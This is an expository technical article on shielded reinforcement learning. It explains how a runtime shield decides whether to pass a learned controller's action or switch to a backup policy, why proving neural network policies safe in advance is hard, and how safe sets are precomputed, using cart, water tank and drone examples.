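# Checking at Run Time Whether a Learned Policy Can Be Used Safely in Shielded Reinforcement Learning

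## What the shield has to decide at each step

Shielding is a way to run a machine with a controller that nobody has proved safe. The controller usually comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its actions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The result is typically a neural network that does well on average but has no worst-case guarantee. A shield sits between the network and the machine. At every step, it either passes on the network's action or replaces it with the action of a second, simpler controller whose only task is safety.

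*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) compares shielding with two other ways of making reinforcement learning safer. Designers can shape the reward so that dangerous actions score badly, or add a separate cost that training has to keep low. Both methods make dangerous actions rarer, but they usually don't guarantee safety. Shielding can, provided the shield's model of the world is correct.

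### The cart and its two controllers

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. For a cart rolling along a straight track towards a wall, these are its distance from the wall and its speed. The list has to be complete enough to determine what happens next, so distance alone is not enough. For a walking robot, the list includes the angles of the joints and how fast they are changing. If the robot must also cope with unfamiliar surroundings, the list grows again. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) includes the environment and its obstacles in the state.

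The *action* is what the controller chooses, here how hard the motor pushes or the brakes grip. The *dynamics* are the function f that gives the next state from the current state xₜ and action uₜ, so xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). For the cart, f comes from basic mechanics. Real machines are also subject to *disturbances*, random influences on the next state that the controller cannot choose, such as a gust of wind or a patch of oil on the track. Bastani leaves these out and assumes f is known.

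A *policy*, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to every state. If a single policy chooses every action and nothing is random, the starting state determines the whole trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on.

The cart has two policies. The *learned policy*, π̂, comes from reinforcement learning. It might be trained to reach the far end of the track as quickly as possible, and the theory assumes nothing about how it works inside. The *backup policy*, π_backup, only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety. On the cart, it brakes as hard as it can. Bastani's running example is the cart-pole, a cart with a hinged pole balanced on top. Its learned policy drives the cart to the right as fast as possible and may drop the pole, while its backup policy steadies the pole and makes no progress to the right.

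*Safe states* are the states that violate no safety constraint at this moment, whatever happens next. For the cart, that means any state with some distance left to the wall. An *invariant set* is a set of safe states that the system never leaves while a given policy is in control. A cart standing still with its brakes on is in such a set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, Li and Xu, 2021) gives a landed quadcopter and a walking robot at a standstill as further examples. Formally, a set X_inv inside the safe states X_safe is invariant under π if f(x, π(x)) lies in X_inv for every x in X_inv. Since no single step leaves the set, by induction no number of steps can. Invariance depends on the policy as well as the set, since a standing cart stays still if the policy brakes but moves if it applies the throttle.

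The *shield* chooses between the two policies. In Bastani's formulation, it is itself a policy, π_shield, which outputs either π̂(x) or π_backup(x) in any state x.

### Why "safe now" is not enough

The cart is 10 m from the wall, moving at 9 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Full braking stops it in 9/5 = 1.8 seconds at an average speed of 4.5 m/s, so it travels 8.1 m and stops 1.9 m from the wall. The formula v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration, also gives 8.1 m.

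If the same cart is 8 m from the wall at the same speed, it has still not hit anything, so an alarm triggered by contact would be silent. But the cart needs 8.1 m to stop. Even with full braking it will hit the wall at 1 m/s, and no controller can prevent the collision.

| Distance to the wall | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Outcome under full braking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m | 9 m/s | 8.1 m | stops 1.9 m short of the wall |
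| 8 m | 9 m/s | 8.1 m | hits the wall at 1 m/s |
| 10 m | 11 m/s | 12.1 m | hits the wall at about 4.6 m/s |
| 3 m | 5 m/s | 2.5 m | stops 0.5 m short of the wall |

All four states are safe now, but in two of them the cart can no longer stop in time. Neither distance nor speed alone is enough to identify those two. The cart at 3 m can stop, for example, while one of the carts at 10 m cannot. The shield has to compare the distance with the stopping distance, v²/2a. Because the speed is squared, a cart going twice as fast needs four times the distance to stop.

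Systems without brakes can also reach a state where nothing has gone wrong yet but failure can no longer be ruled out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never fill up. Its inflow valve, once open, has to stay open for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres a second may flow in while nothing flows out. The tank is still safe at 94 litres, but opening the valve then could add 6 litres and fill it, so the shield has to forbid opening the valve at any level above 93.

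Könighofer and colleagues use the example of a drone flying between buildings on a grid of cells in a southwest wind. In one cell next to a building, the drone is undamaged, but the wind can push it into the wall whether it heads north or east. They call such a state dangerous and reserve the word "safe" for states from which the agent can always avoid a crash. Bastani uses the word more broadly and counts the doomed cart at 8 m as safe.

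The shield therefore has to check whether the backup policy could still rescue the system from the state that the learned policy's next action would produce. Checking that the present state is safe is not enough. A *recoverable state* is one from which the backup policy reaches an invariant set within N steps, passing only through safe states. The number N is the *recovery horizon*. If the next state is recoverable, the shield can allow the learned policy's action, because the backup policy will still be able to rescue the system one step later.

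Whether a state is recoverable depends on both the state and the backup policy. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) observe in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a backup policy that brings the agent to a halt avoids a collision only if the agent has enough distance to stop within its deceleration limits. If worn brakes reduce the cart's deceleration from 5 m/s² to 4, its stopping distance from 9 m/s grows to just over 10.1 m. The state in the first row of the table is then no longer recoverable, even though its distance and speed are the same.

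For the cart, the shield can decide with one line of algebra. A running robot has no such formula, but its shield must still decide within the *control period*, the time between two successive actions.

### Two aims, one of them mandatory

Bastani states the shielding problem in terms of two goals. The first concerns performance. Each step incurs a loss ℓ(x, u), for instance a penalty for every moment the cart has not arrived, and the learned policy's training aims to minimise the expected total

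L(π) = E[ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_{T−1}, u_{T−1})],

where E stands for the average over starting states and T is the number of steps that count. The second goal is safety: from every allowed starting state, xₜ must lie in X_safe for all t ≥ 0. The time spans differ. Performance counts over T steps, while the safety requirement has no end date.

When choosing between the two policies, the shield must never let the system leave the safe states. It should also use the learned policy as often as possible, but this is not mandatory. For example, a shielded cart is allowed to be slow as long as it never hits the wall.

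Safety and frequent use of the learned policy are each easy to achieve alone. A shield that always brakes meets the safety requirement for a cart that starts at rest, but the cart never moves. One that always approves the learned policy uses it as often as possible but provides no protection. The difficulty is choosing between the two policies at each step, which Bastani calls the key challenge. The 2021 paper by Bastani and colleagues uses the same phrase for a more specific task, checking when the backup policy is guaranteed to be safe.

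The check can make two kinds of error. A *false approval* accepts a state that is not recoverable, and the cart may hit the wall. A *false refusal* rejects a recoverable state, and the cart brakes unnecessarily. Safety ranks above performance, so a false approval is the worse error. A designer who is unsure about a state can therefore have the check refuse it, since a needless refusal only reduces performance.

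This holds only if braking still works from where the cart is now. To ensure that it does at the start, Bastani assumes that every initial state lies in the invariant set, which for the cart means starting at rest.

After refusing to use the learned policy at one step, the shield can allow it again at a later step. In Bastani's example of a robot that runs as fast as it can without falling, the backup policy slows the robot down, and the shield returns control to the learned policy as soon as it is safe, even if the robot has not stopped.

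The problem statement uses "as often as possible" as a simplified stand-in for doing the task well, but the two can differ. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of an agent that stops in front of an obstacle when it could have steered around it. The agent stays safe but earns little reward.

### From factory upgrades to learned policies

Engineers were using trusted controllers to monitor untrusted ones before the untrusted ones were neural networks. In the 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute studied factories and defence systems whose operators were afraid to change the software, because one bad upgrade could halt production or worse. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. This doesn't help with upgrades, because a new version has no effect if it runs on a minority of the computers,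 and a faulty one brings the system down if it runs on the majority.

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) proposed the Simplex architecture in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. It lets new application software run the plant while a trusted safety controller stands by to take over. They demonstrated it on a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked; according to the report, control performance could improve but not degrade. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the architecture to a vapour deposition process used to make semiconductors.

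The 1995 report already separates states that cause damage ("mishap" states) from hazardous states that have not yet done so, but it illustrates a safety margin as the shortest distance to the edge of a cliff, which leaves out speed. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, later gave a rule closer to what the cart needs. It is enough to establish that a complex controller's command leads to a state still within the stability margin, the region where the simple controller can cope, without establishing that the command is correct. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. While the sophisticated controller is in use, the aircraft should stay inside the envelope in which the secondary one could take over.

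Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning, taking the word "shield" from earlier work by Bloem and others on enforcing safety properties while a system runs. They build the shield from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as the rule about the water tank's valve. The specification and a coarse finite model of the environment define a game between the controller and its surroundings, and solving this game before learning starts produces the shield. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe action afterward. They prove that the shield enforces the specification as long as the model holds, and that it interferes no more than necessary.

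The water tank game has 602 states, and a computer can work through all of them. A cart's distance and speed vary continuously, but Banerjee and colleagues note that the complexity of constructing such a shield restricted this early approach to discrete states and actions.

By 2021, Bastani and colleagues were treating "simplex architecture" and "shielding" as two names for one scheme. At every step during operation, Bastani's 2019 method, *model predictive shielding*, simulates the backup policy from the state that the learned policy is about to enter, rather than computing the recoverable states in advance. Bastani argues that checking a single state takes far less computation than proving safety from all of them, especially when the robot may meet obstacles that nobody could list beforehand. A parallel line of work, model predictive safety certification, also checks during operation, but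 it solves an optimisation problem instead of simulating a ready-made backup policy, and it had concentrated on linear dynamics.

The approach is still in use. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares model predictive shielding with two related methods. It calls the learned policy the "nominal policy" and the shield the "safety filter". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) keeps the idea of a recoverable state but allows for random disturbances and noisy observations, so it requires only that recovery succeed with high probability.

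## Why proving a learned policy safe before deployment is hard

Nobody would need a shield if an engineer could prove in advance that the learned policy keeps the machine in safe states. *Ahead-of-time verification* is a proof of this kind, completed before deployment and valid from every allowed initial state. The property to prove is the safety goal from the shielding problem, now applied to the learned policy alone. In the notation of Bastani, it is:

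for all x₀ in X₀ and all t ≥ 0: xₜ ∈ X_safe, where xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π̂(xₜ)).

X₀ is the set of allowed initial states. The words "for all" occur twice, and testing can't establish either of them.

### Every starting state, for all time

The set of starting states, X₀, is usually infinite, so tests can cover only some of it. In Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning exercise, a car with a weak engine has to back up one hill to gain the momentum to climb the other. Programmers count the exercise as solved when the car averages a reward of at least 90 over 100 trials. In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) tried to prove a stronger claim, that a network they had trained earns at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4, but from −0.6 it earns only 88. This is a shortfall in performance rather than a crash, but an average over random starts can hide a crash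 in the same way.

Proving that the policy is safe for all times is a separate difficulty. If the proof only has to cover the first T steps, the problem is finite. It is enough to check whether any sequence x₀, x₁, …, x_T obeys the dynamics, starts in X₀ and contains an unsafe state. If none does, the policy is safe for T steps, but it may still be unsafe at step T + 1. Bastani trained a cart-pole policy on runs of 200 steps, and it was perfectly safe in tests of that length. When he ran the same policy for 1,000 steps, its measured safety fell to essentially zero.

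A proof that covers all times at once normally needs an invariant set that contains X₀. Someone has to find such a set for the learned policy, then prove that one step from any of its infinitely many states stays inside it.

### What the neural network adds

Many networks consist of *ReLUs* (rectified linear units). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs max(0, sum). It is active when the sum is positive and inactive when the sum is negative. Suppose a cart's network contains the unit max(0, v − 4), where v is the speed in m/s. The unit outputs 0 below 4 m/s and v − 4 above it. It therefore divides the cart's states into two regions with a different linear formula in each.

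For a fixed set of active units, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, which is easy to check. But n units can be active or inactive in up to 2ⁿ combinations, so the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially. For 300 units, 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a solver that treats every ReLU as two possible cases may have to solve a separate linear problem for every combination.

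A cleverer method can skip many combinations, but probably not in every case. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies others. If the output constraints describe a dangerous command, such an input is a counterexample, and showing that none exists amounts to a proof of safety. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, since one only has to run it through the network, but finding one is as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical clauses. No known algorithm for such problems avoids exponential time in the worst case.

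Verifying a network usually takes less work than the worst case. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, puts off splitting a ReLU into its active and inactive cases for as long as it can. They often found that after it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the rest needed no splitting. They tested it on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property required the network's score for the advisory "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when an intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on the other four.

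Even these proofs cover only a single pass through the network. They show that certain sensor readings never produce certain advisories, but not that an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

That further question involves a closed loop, in which the network's action changes the state and the new state becomes the network's next input. Written out for two steps, the loop is

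x₁ = f(x₀, π̂(x₀)),
x₂ = f(x₁, π̂(x₁)) = f(f(x₀, π̂(x₀)), π̂(f(x₀, π̂(x₀)))).

Each additional time step adds another copy of the network to the proof. The cart-pole policy of Bastani and colleagues has 200 ReLUs, so a proof over 200 steps involves 40,000 of them. The dynamics f are also nonlinear for most machines, so the problem stays nonlinear even after a solver has determined which ReLUs are active. Ivanov and colleagues point out that solvers built for ReLU networks can represent such dynamics only in special cases.

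### What an algorithm can decide

A question is *decidable* if some algorithm answers it correctly in finite time for every possible input. Ivanov and colleagues note that whether a nonlinear system, including a closed loop, can reach a given set of states is undecidable, except for particular classes of system.

Their own positive results concern the network alone. It uses sigmoid units, which replace the sharp corner of the ReLU with a smooth S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For a network with one hidden sigmoid layer, they prove that it is decidable which outputs a given range of inputs can produce, provided certain constants are rational. For deeper networks, the same holds if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true.

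Verisig takes a different approach to the closed loop. The slope of a sigmoid obeys σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so each neuron's output is the end point of a differential equation that starts at 0.5 and runs for one unit of artificial time. Verisig replaces every neuron with its equation and joins these to the equations of the machine. The result is a *hybrid system*, which combines continuous change with sudden switches, and for which analysis tools already existed.

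Undecidability means that no tool is guaranteed to give an answer for every robot, though a proof may still be possible for a particular one. *Case Study* (2019), which deals with a racing car steered by a neural network, notes that reachability becomes decidable for a broad class of nonlinear systems if the designer accepts an answer for constraints loosened by a small margin δ.

### Bounds that widen until the proof fails

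Because exact answers are impossible or too slow to compute, most tools *over-approximate*. At each step, they compute a set that contains every state the system could be in, and usually some it could not. If this set stays within the safe states, the policy is safe. If it doesn't, there is no way to tell from the result whether the policy is dangerous or the set is just too large.

A small example shows how the excess builds up. Let p be a cart's distance in metres from a mark on the track, positive to the right and negative to the left. At each step the policy moves the cart halfway back to the mark, so the action is u = −p/2 and the next position is p + u = p/2. The cart starts within 1 m of the mark and must stay within 5 m, so the policy is obviously safe.

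Suppose a tool keeps only a range for each quantity. It starts with p between −1 and 1, which puts u between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two ranges gives a next position between −1.5 and 1.5. The ranges don't record that u always points towards the mark, so the tool allows for a cart at 1 m moving another half metre outwards.

| Step | Farthest the cart can really be from the mark | Bound from adding the ranges |
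| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 2.25 m |
| 3 | 0.125 m | 3.38 m |
| 4 | 0.0625 m | 5.06 m |

At step 4 the bound passes 5 m and the proof fails, although the real cart is within 7 cm of the mark.

Cutting the starting range into pieces delays the failure. With 20 pieces, each 0.1 m wide, the same method does not fail until step 12. Those eight extra steps take 20 times the work, and every further eight would multiply the work by about 20 again. If the state had four variables instead of one, cutting each of them into 20 would give 160,000 pieces.

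Good tools lose much less than this because they track the link between state and action as a formula, which would give the exact answer in this example. With nonlinear dynamics, though, the formula is an approximation, and each step starts with the error from the step before. Bastani observes that this error quickly compounds and makes verification fail even when the policy is safe.

Ivanov and colleagues also had to split the starting range, using 13 pieces, because their Mountain Car network's behavior varies greatly with the starting position and a single wide range produced large errors. Twelve of the proofs succeeded, taking between 8 and 24 minutes each and about three hours in total. The proof did not succeed for the thirteenth piece, which contained the start at −0.6. The network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons, the state had two variables, and most runs lasted at most 100 steps.

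### The cart-pole measurement

Bastani and colleagues measured how verification time grows with the number of steps by running a then state-of-the-art verifier on a cart-pole policy with different time horizons T. The running time grew roughly a hundredfold between T = 10 and T = 20, and was about 24 minutes at T = 25. They extrapolated that T = 200, the length of their training runs, would take over 10³⁰ years. At a hundredfold every ten steps, the time grows by a factor of 10³⁵ between T = 25 and T = 200, and 10³⁵ times 24 minutes is about 5 × 10³⁰ years.

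The last figure is extrapolated from a trend observed up to 25 steps, for one verifier and one policy, both from 2018. The policy comes from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), which turns trained networks into decision trees because trees are easier to verify. The timed policy may therefore have been a tree rather than a neural network. If it was, the steep growth came from chaining many steps together, not from the network. A tree divides the states into regions, each with its own rule, so the number of possible sequences of regions multiplies with every step.

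The same 2018 work contains a much faster proof, completed in 3.9 seconds, that a cart-pole policy is stable. Stability means roughly that the pole returns to upright after a small push. Because it concerns all future time, proving it can be faster than proving a property over only 25 steps. This proof holds only for a polynomial approximation of the cart-pole's dynamics.

### Verifiers in 2026

ARCH-COMP, a friendly annual competition, compares tools for neural control loops. Its sister competition, VNN-COMP, covers networks on their own. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmark problems, all run on the same hardware. The table shows the running times of three of the tools on some of the harder problems. It leaves out the fourth, immrax, which solves slightly different problems because it assumes the controller acts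 continuously instead of once per control period.

| Problem | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 227 s, for a smaller set of starting states | no proof | no proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
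| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof | no proof |

The cart-pole row shows that the 2021 extrapolation of hundredfold growth every ten steps does not hold for all verifiers. CORA covered 500 steps in less than four minutes, while the older verifier needed 24 minutes for 25 steps. The two cart-poles differ in their controllers and in the property to prove, so these times don't give a speed-up factor. CORA passes a set of states forward from step to step instead of listing every combination of cases, so each additional step takes little time as long as the set stays small. The controller probably helps keep it small, since it has to bring every starting state to within a thousandth of a unit of the target position and angle.

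However, CORA succeeded only after its developers cut the range of starting values to 40% in each of the four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail here because of the short control period, 0.02 seconds, which makes the network and the state interact so often that the bounds grow too loose.

Loose bounds also explain other gaps in the table. The quadrotor's controller appears to work in simulations, but JuliaReach could verify it only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower in each dimension. CROWN-Reach verified it for the full ranges by splitting them into 1,024 pieces. In the docking problem, CORA's simulated spacecraft look stable, but the computed set of reachable states "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear safety rule, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the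 other spacecraft.

The two navigation rows show that training matters as much as the verifier. Both controllers have the same size and task, but the developers trained one the ordinary way, on single states, and the other on whole sets of states, so that small differences in the input would change its actions less. CORA took about 180 times longer on the ordinary one. A designer who plans for a proof from the start can therefore make it much easier, though this doesn't help with a policy that somebody else has already trained.

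Progress from year to year is uneven. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) recorded up to tenfold speed-ups over the previous year. Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, but the list of solved problems hardly changed. The networks remain small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

For small networks over short periods, proofs that looked hopeless in 2021 now take seconds or minutes if the starting states lie close together. But none of the 12 problems requires proving safety over unlimited time. The longest covers 40 seconds, and it is the only one no tool has solved.

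### Failed proofs and retrained policies

Faster verifiers would still leave two problems. One is that a failed proof doesn't repair the policy, which both Bastani's 2019 paper and its 2021 successor stress. At best the verifier returns a counterexample. Katz and colleagues found an input for which a collision-avoidance network's advisory was inconsistent with the table the network was supposed to reproduce, and the remedy was to retrain the network. Ivanov and colleagues suggest training the Mountain Car network on more runs that start between −0.6 and −0.59. Retraining may remove the fault, but it comes with no guarantee. When the verifier returns only "unknown", the engineer doesn't know whether there is a fault.

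A proof also applies to only one set of network weights, and retraining changes them. If Ivanov and colleagues retrained their network to fix the thirteenth piece, the proofs for the other twelve would no longer apply, and the three hours of computing would have to be repeated. The new network might then fail somewhere else. A robot that keeps learning in operation would need a new proof before using each update.

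A shield avoids this cycle because its guarantee depends on the backup policy. Engineers can retrain or replace the learned policy as often as they like, and what they have proved about the backup policy still holds.

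## Safe sets computed before deployment

Before deployment, engineers can compute and store the states from which some controller could still keep the system safe, instead of proving that the learned policy is safe. These states form a *precomputed safe set*. During operation, the shield predicts the state that the learned policy's next action would produce and checks whether that state is in the set. The learned policy isn't used to compute the set, so the size of its neural network doesn't affect that computation.

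Bastani and colleagues write this kind of shield as

π_shield(x) = π̂(x) if f(x, π̂(x)) lies in X_inv, and π_backup(x) otherwise,

where X_inv is invariant under the backup policy. Either action leads to a state in X_inv, so a system that starts there never leaves. The hard part is computing X_inv.

### Deleting the states that cannot be saved

If the system has finitely many states and actions, a short algorithm finds the set:

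1. Start with all safe states.
2. For each state still in the set, look for an action whose every possible outcome is also in the set. If there is none, delete the state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

Suppose a cart moves along a track divided into cells, with 0 to 6 free cells in front of the wall and a speed of 0 to 3. In each step, the cart moves forward by as many cells as its current speed, while the controller lowers the speed by 1, holds it or raises it by 1. The cart crashes if its speed is greater than the number of free cells. There are 28 safe states, and the table shows the round in which the algorithm deletes each one.

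| Speed | 0 free cells | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 1 | round 1 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 2 | round 1 | round 1 | round 2 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 3 | round 1 | round 1 | round 1 | round 2 | round 2 | round 3 | kept |

Round 1 deletes the six states in which the cart crashes on the next step whatever the controller does. The state with 2 free cells and speed 2 survives this round. From there, the cart reaches the wall with a speed of at least 1, and round 1 deleted all such states, so round 2 deletes this one. Round 3 deletes the state with 5 free cells and speed 3, because the cart's best option was to brake into the state that round 2 deleted. Round 4 deletes nothing, and 18 states remain.

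The shield permits any action that leads to a state still in the set. Only braking does so with 6 free cells at speed 3, while all three actions do with 4 free cells at speed 1. Choosing one permitted action for each state in the set gives a backup policy under which the set is invariant.

The algorithm always stops, because every round except the last deletes at least one state. It also finds the largest possible set. Let C be any set of safe states in which every state has an action that is sure to stay in C. Round 1 can't delete a state of C, because that action leads only to states in C, and none of them has been deleted yet. The same argument applies to every later round, so the final set contains all of C.

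Precomputation lets a shield use the maximal safe set, so it blocks an action only if, according to the model, no controller could guarantee safety afterwards. A check tied to one backup policy, such as full braking, also blocks actions that lead to states from which a car could escape only by steering. The lookup is also fast, since it takes one step of the model and one read from memory, however far in the future the danger lies.

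Stopping the algorithm early can leave unsafe states in the set. After k rounds, the set contains the states from which a controller can stay safe for k steps, but from some of them it may be impossible to stay safe for k + 1. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of such a limit in a problem where the agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but is risky. When the shields had a horizon of at most 75 steps, 40.1% of the trained agent's episodes were unsafe, compared with none when the horizon was 100 steps or more.

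Step 2 requires an action that works whatever happens next, as if an opponent chose the outcome. Computer scientists call this problem a *safety game*. Alshiekh and colleagues built their water tank shield by solving one.

### Bounding the risk instead of excluding it

Worst-case reasoning can make a shield block every useful action. Suppose the cart's brakes sometimes fail to reduce its speed. They could fail at every step, so the algorithm deletes every state in which the cart is moving. The shield would then never let the cart leave its starting position.

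Probabilistic shields therefore limit the chance of an accident. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action u in state x as

risk(x, u) = Σ P(x′ | x, u) · r(x′).

The sum runs over all possible next states x′. P(x′ | x, u) is the probability of reaching x′, and r(x′) is the lowest probability of an accident that any policy can achieve from x′. The formula assumes that after this one action, the controller behaves as safely as it can.

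Suppose the brakes fail independently with probability 0.1 at each step. A cart with 1 free cell at speed 1 then has a risk of 0.1 if it brakes, because one failure causes a crash. With 2 free cells, a crash takes two failures in a row, so the risk is 0.01. With 3 free cells at speed 1, the actions compare as follows.

| Action | Possible next states | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | standing still (0.9), or 2 free cells at speed 1 (0.1) | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 |
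| Hold speed | 2 free cells at speed 1 | 0.01 |
| Accelerate | 2 free cells at speed 2 | 1 |

The designer sets a threshold, and the shield permits every action whose risk is at or below it. At a threshold of 0.05, the cart may brake or hold its speed, but at 0.005 it may only brake. Sometimes no action meets the threshold, as with 1 free cell at speed 1 and a threshold of 0.05. A common fallback is to allow only the least risky action.

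A risk threshold for each decision does not bound the risk of a whole run. A system that accepts a 1% risk a hundred separate times has about a 63% chance of an accident. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that their shield does not account for the risk the agent has already taken. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) limits the risk of the whole run with a budget. Its shield tracks how much probability of failure is still available and permits only choices that stay within it.

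### Grids for continuous states

A real cart's distance and speed vary continuously, so no algorithm can go through its states one by one. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* replaces the yes-or-no question of membership with a number, which it computes on a grid. Let m(x) be the safety margin in state x, for example the distance to the wall. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the best possible controller takes over at x. In discrete time, it satisfies

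V(x) = min( m(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) ).

The worst margin is the smaller of the present margin and the worst future margin. If a disturbance acts on the system, the formula also takes the minimum over all disturbances. In continuous time, the corresponding condition is a partial differential equation called the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which gives the method its name.

For the cart that brakes at 5 m/s², V is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At 9 m/s, V is 1.9 m when the cart is 10 m from the wall and −0.1 m when it is 8 m away. The safe set consists of the states where V is above zero.

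On a grid, the computation starts with V = m at every point and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. A point whose value falls to zero or below represents a state that the deletion algorithm would remove. Next states usually fall between grid points, so the program has to interpolate, which makes the stored boundary approximate. A designer who wants a guarantee has to allow for this error. According to Bastani and colleagues, the method applies to nonlinear dynamics with a bounded Lipschitz constant, meaning that a small change in the state changes the next state by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

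The assumptions are mild, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, n variables need 100ⁿ points. The figures in the table are based on 4 bytes per value and a computer that updates 10 million points per second.

| State variables | Example | Grid points | Memory | Time for one pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | cart | 10⁴ | 40 kB | 0.001 s |
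| 4 | cart-pole | 10⁸ | 400 MB | 10 s |
| 6 | position and velocity of a drone | 10¹² | 4 TB | 28 hours |
| 12 | quadrotor with tilt and rotation | 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ bytes | 3 billion years |

Faster computers would barely help. A machine a million times faster would still need about 3,000 years for one pass over the quadrotor's grid, and the values take many passes to converge. A coarser grid saves more time, but it makes the boundary less accurate, so the designer has to add a wider margin and the shield blocks more actions.

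### Formulas instead of grids

A formula can describe a safe set without listing its states. A *Lyapunov function* W assigns each state a number that never rises while a given policy is in control. The states with W(x) ≤ c therefore form an invariant set for that policy, and this set is safe if every state in it is safe.

The cart moves halfway back to a mark at each step, so its position p relative to the mark becomes p/2, and W = p² falls to a quarter of its previous value. A cart within 5 m of the mark therefore stays within 5 m forever. Adding ranges failed to prove this for even four steps.

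A *control barrier function* h is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it, and from every state inside, at least one action keeps h at or above zero. It doesn't require a fixed policy. For the cart approaching the wall, h can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. Under full braking, each metre travelled reduces both distances by a metre, so h stays constant. At run time, the shield only has to evaluate h at the next state.

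The function is hard to find. Bastani and colleagues list three methods for computing Lyapunov and barrier functions. One is to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, but the computation again grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The other two avoid this growth but need simpler dynamics. For linear dynamics, solving a matrix equation called the Lyapunov equation is enough. For polynomial dynamics, a *sum-of-squares program* searches for a polynomial and proves the required inequalities by writing certain expressions as sums of squares, which can't be negative. The size of this search grows far more slowly than a grid. For a polynomial of degree four, the solver has to find a matrix with 15 rows when there are four state variables and 91 rows when there are twelve.

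However, the designer has to choose the polynomial's degree in advance. If the true safe set is too complicated for a polynomial of that degree to describe, the search may return only a small part of it, and the shield then rejects many states from which a controller could have kept the system safe. The search may also find nothing, which doesn't prove that no safe set exists. A robot whose feet hit the ground has dynamics that aren't polynomial, so its designer would first have to approximate them.

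### New surroundings

A precomputed safe set also depends on the surroundings. If someone moves a shelf in a warehouse, a robot may no longer be able to avoid a collision from a position and speed that were safe before. Engineers can recompute the set for each layout or make the layout part of the state.

Recomputing a shield is realistic for small problems. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports computation times for shields in Frozen Lake, where an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The computation took 0.15 seconds on average for a 5 × 5 grid and 15.4 seconds for a 50 × 50 grid. These times would be short enough for a robot that receives a new map each morning, but not for one that sees a new obstacle while moving and must choose an action within its control period.

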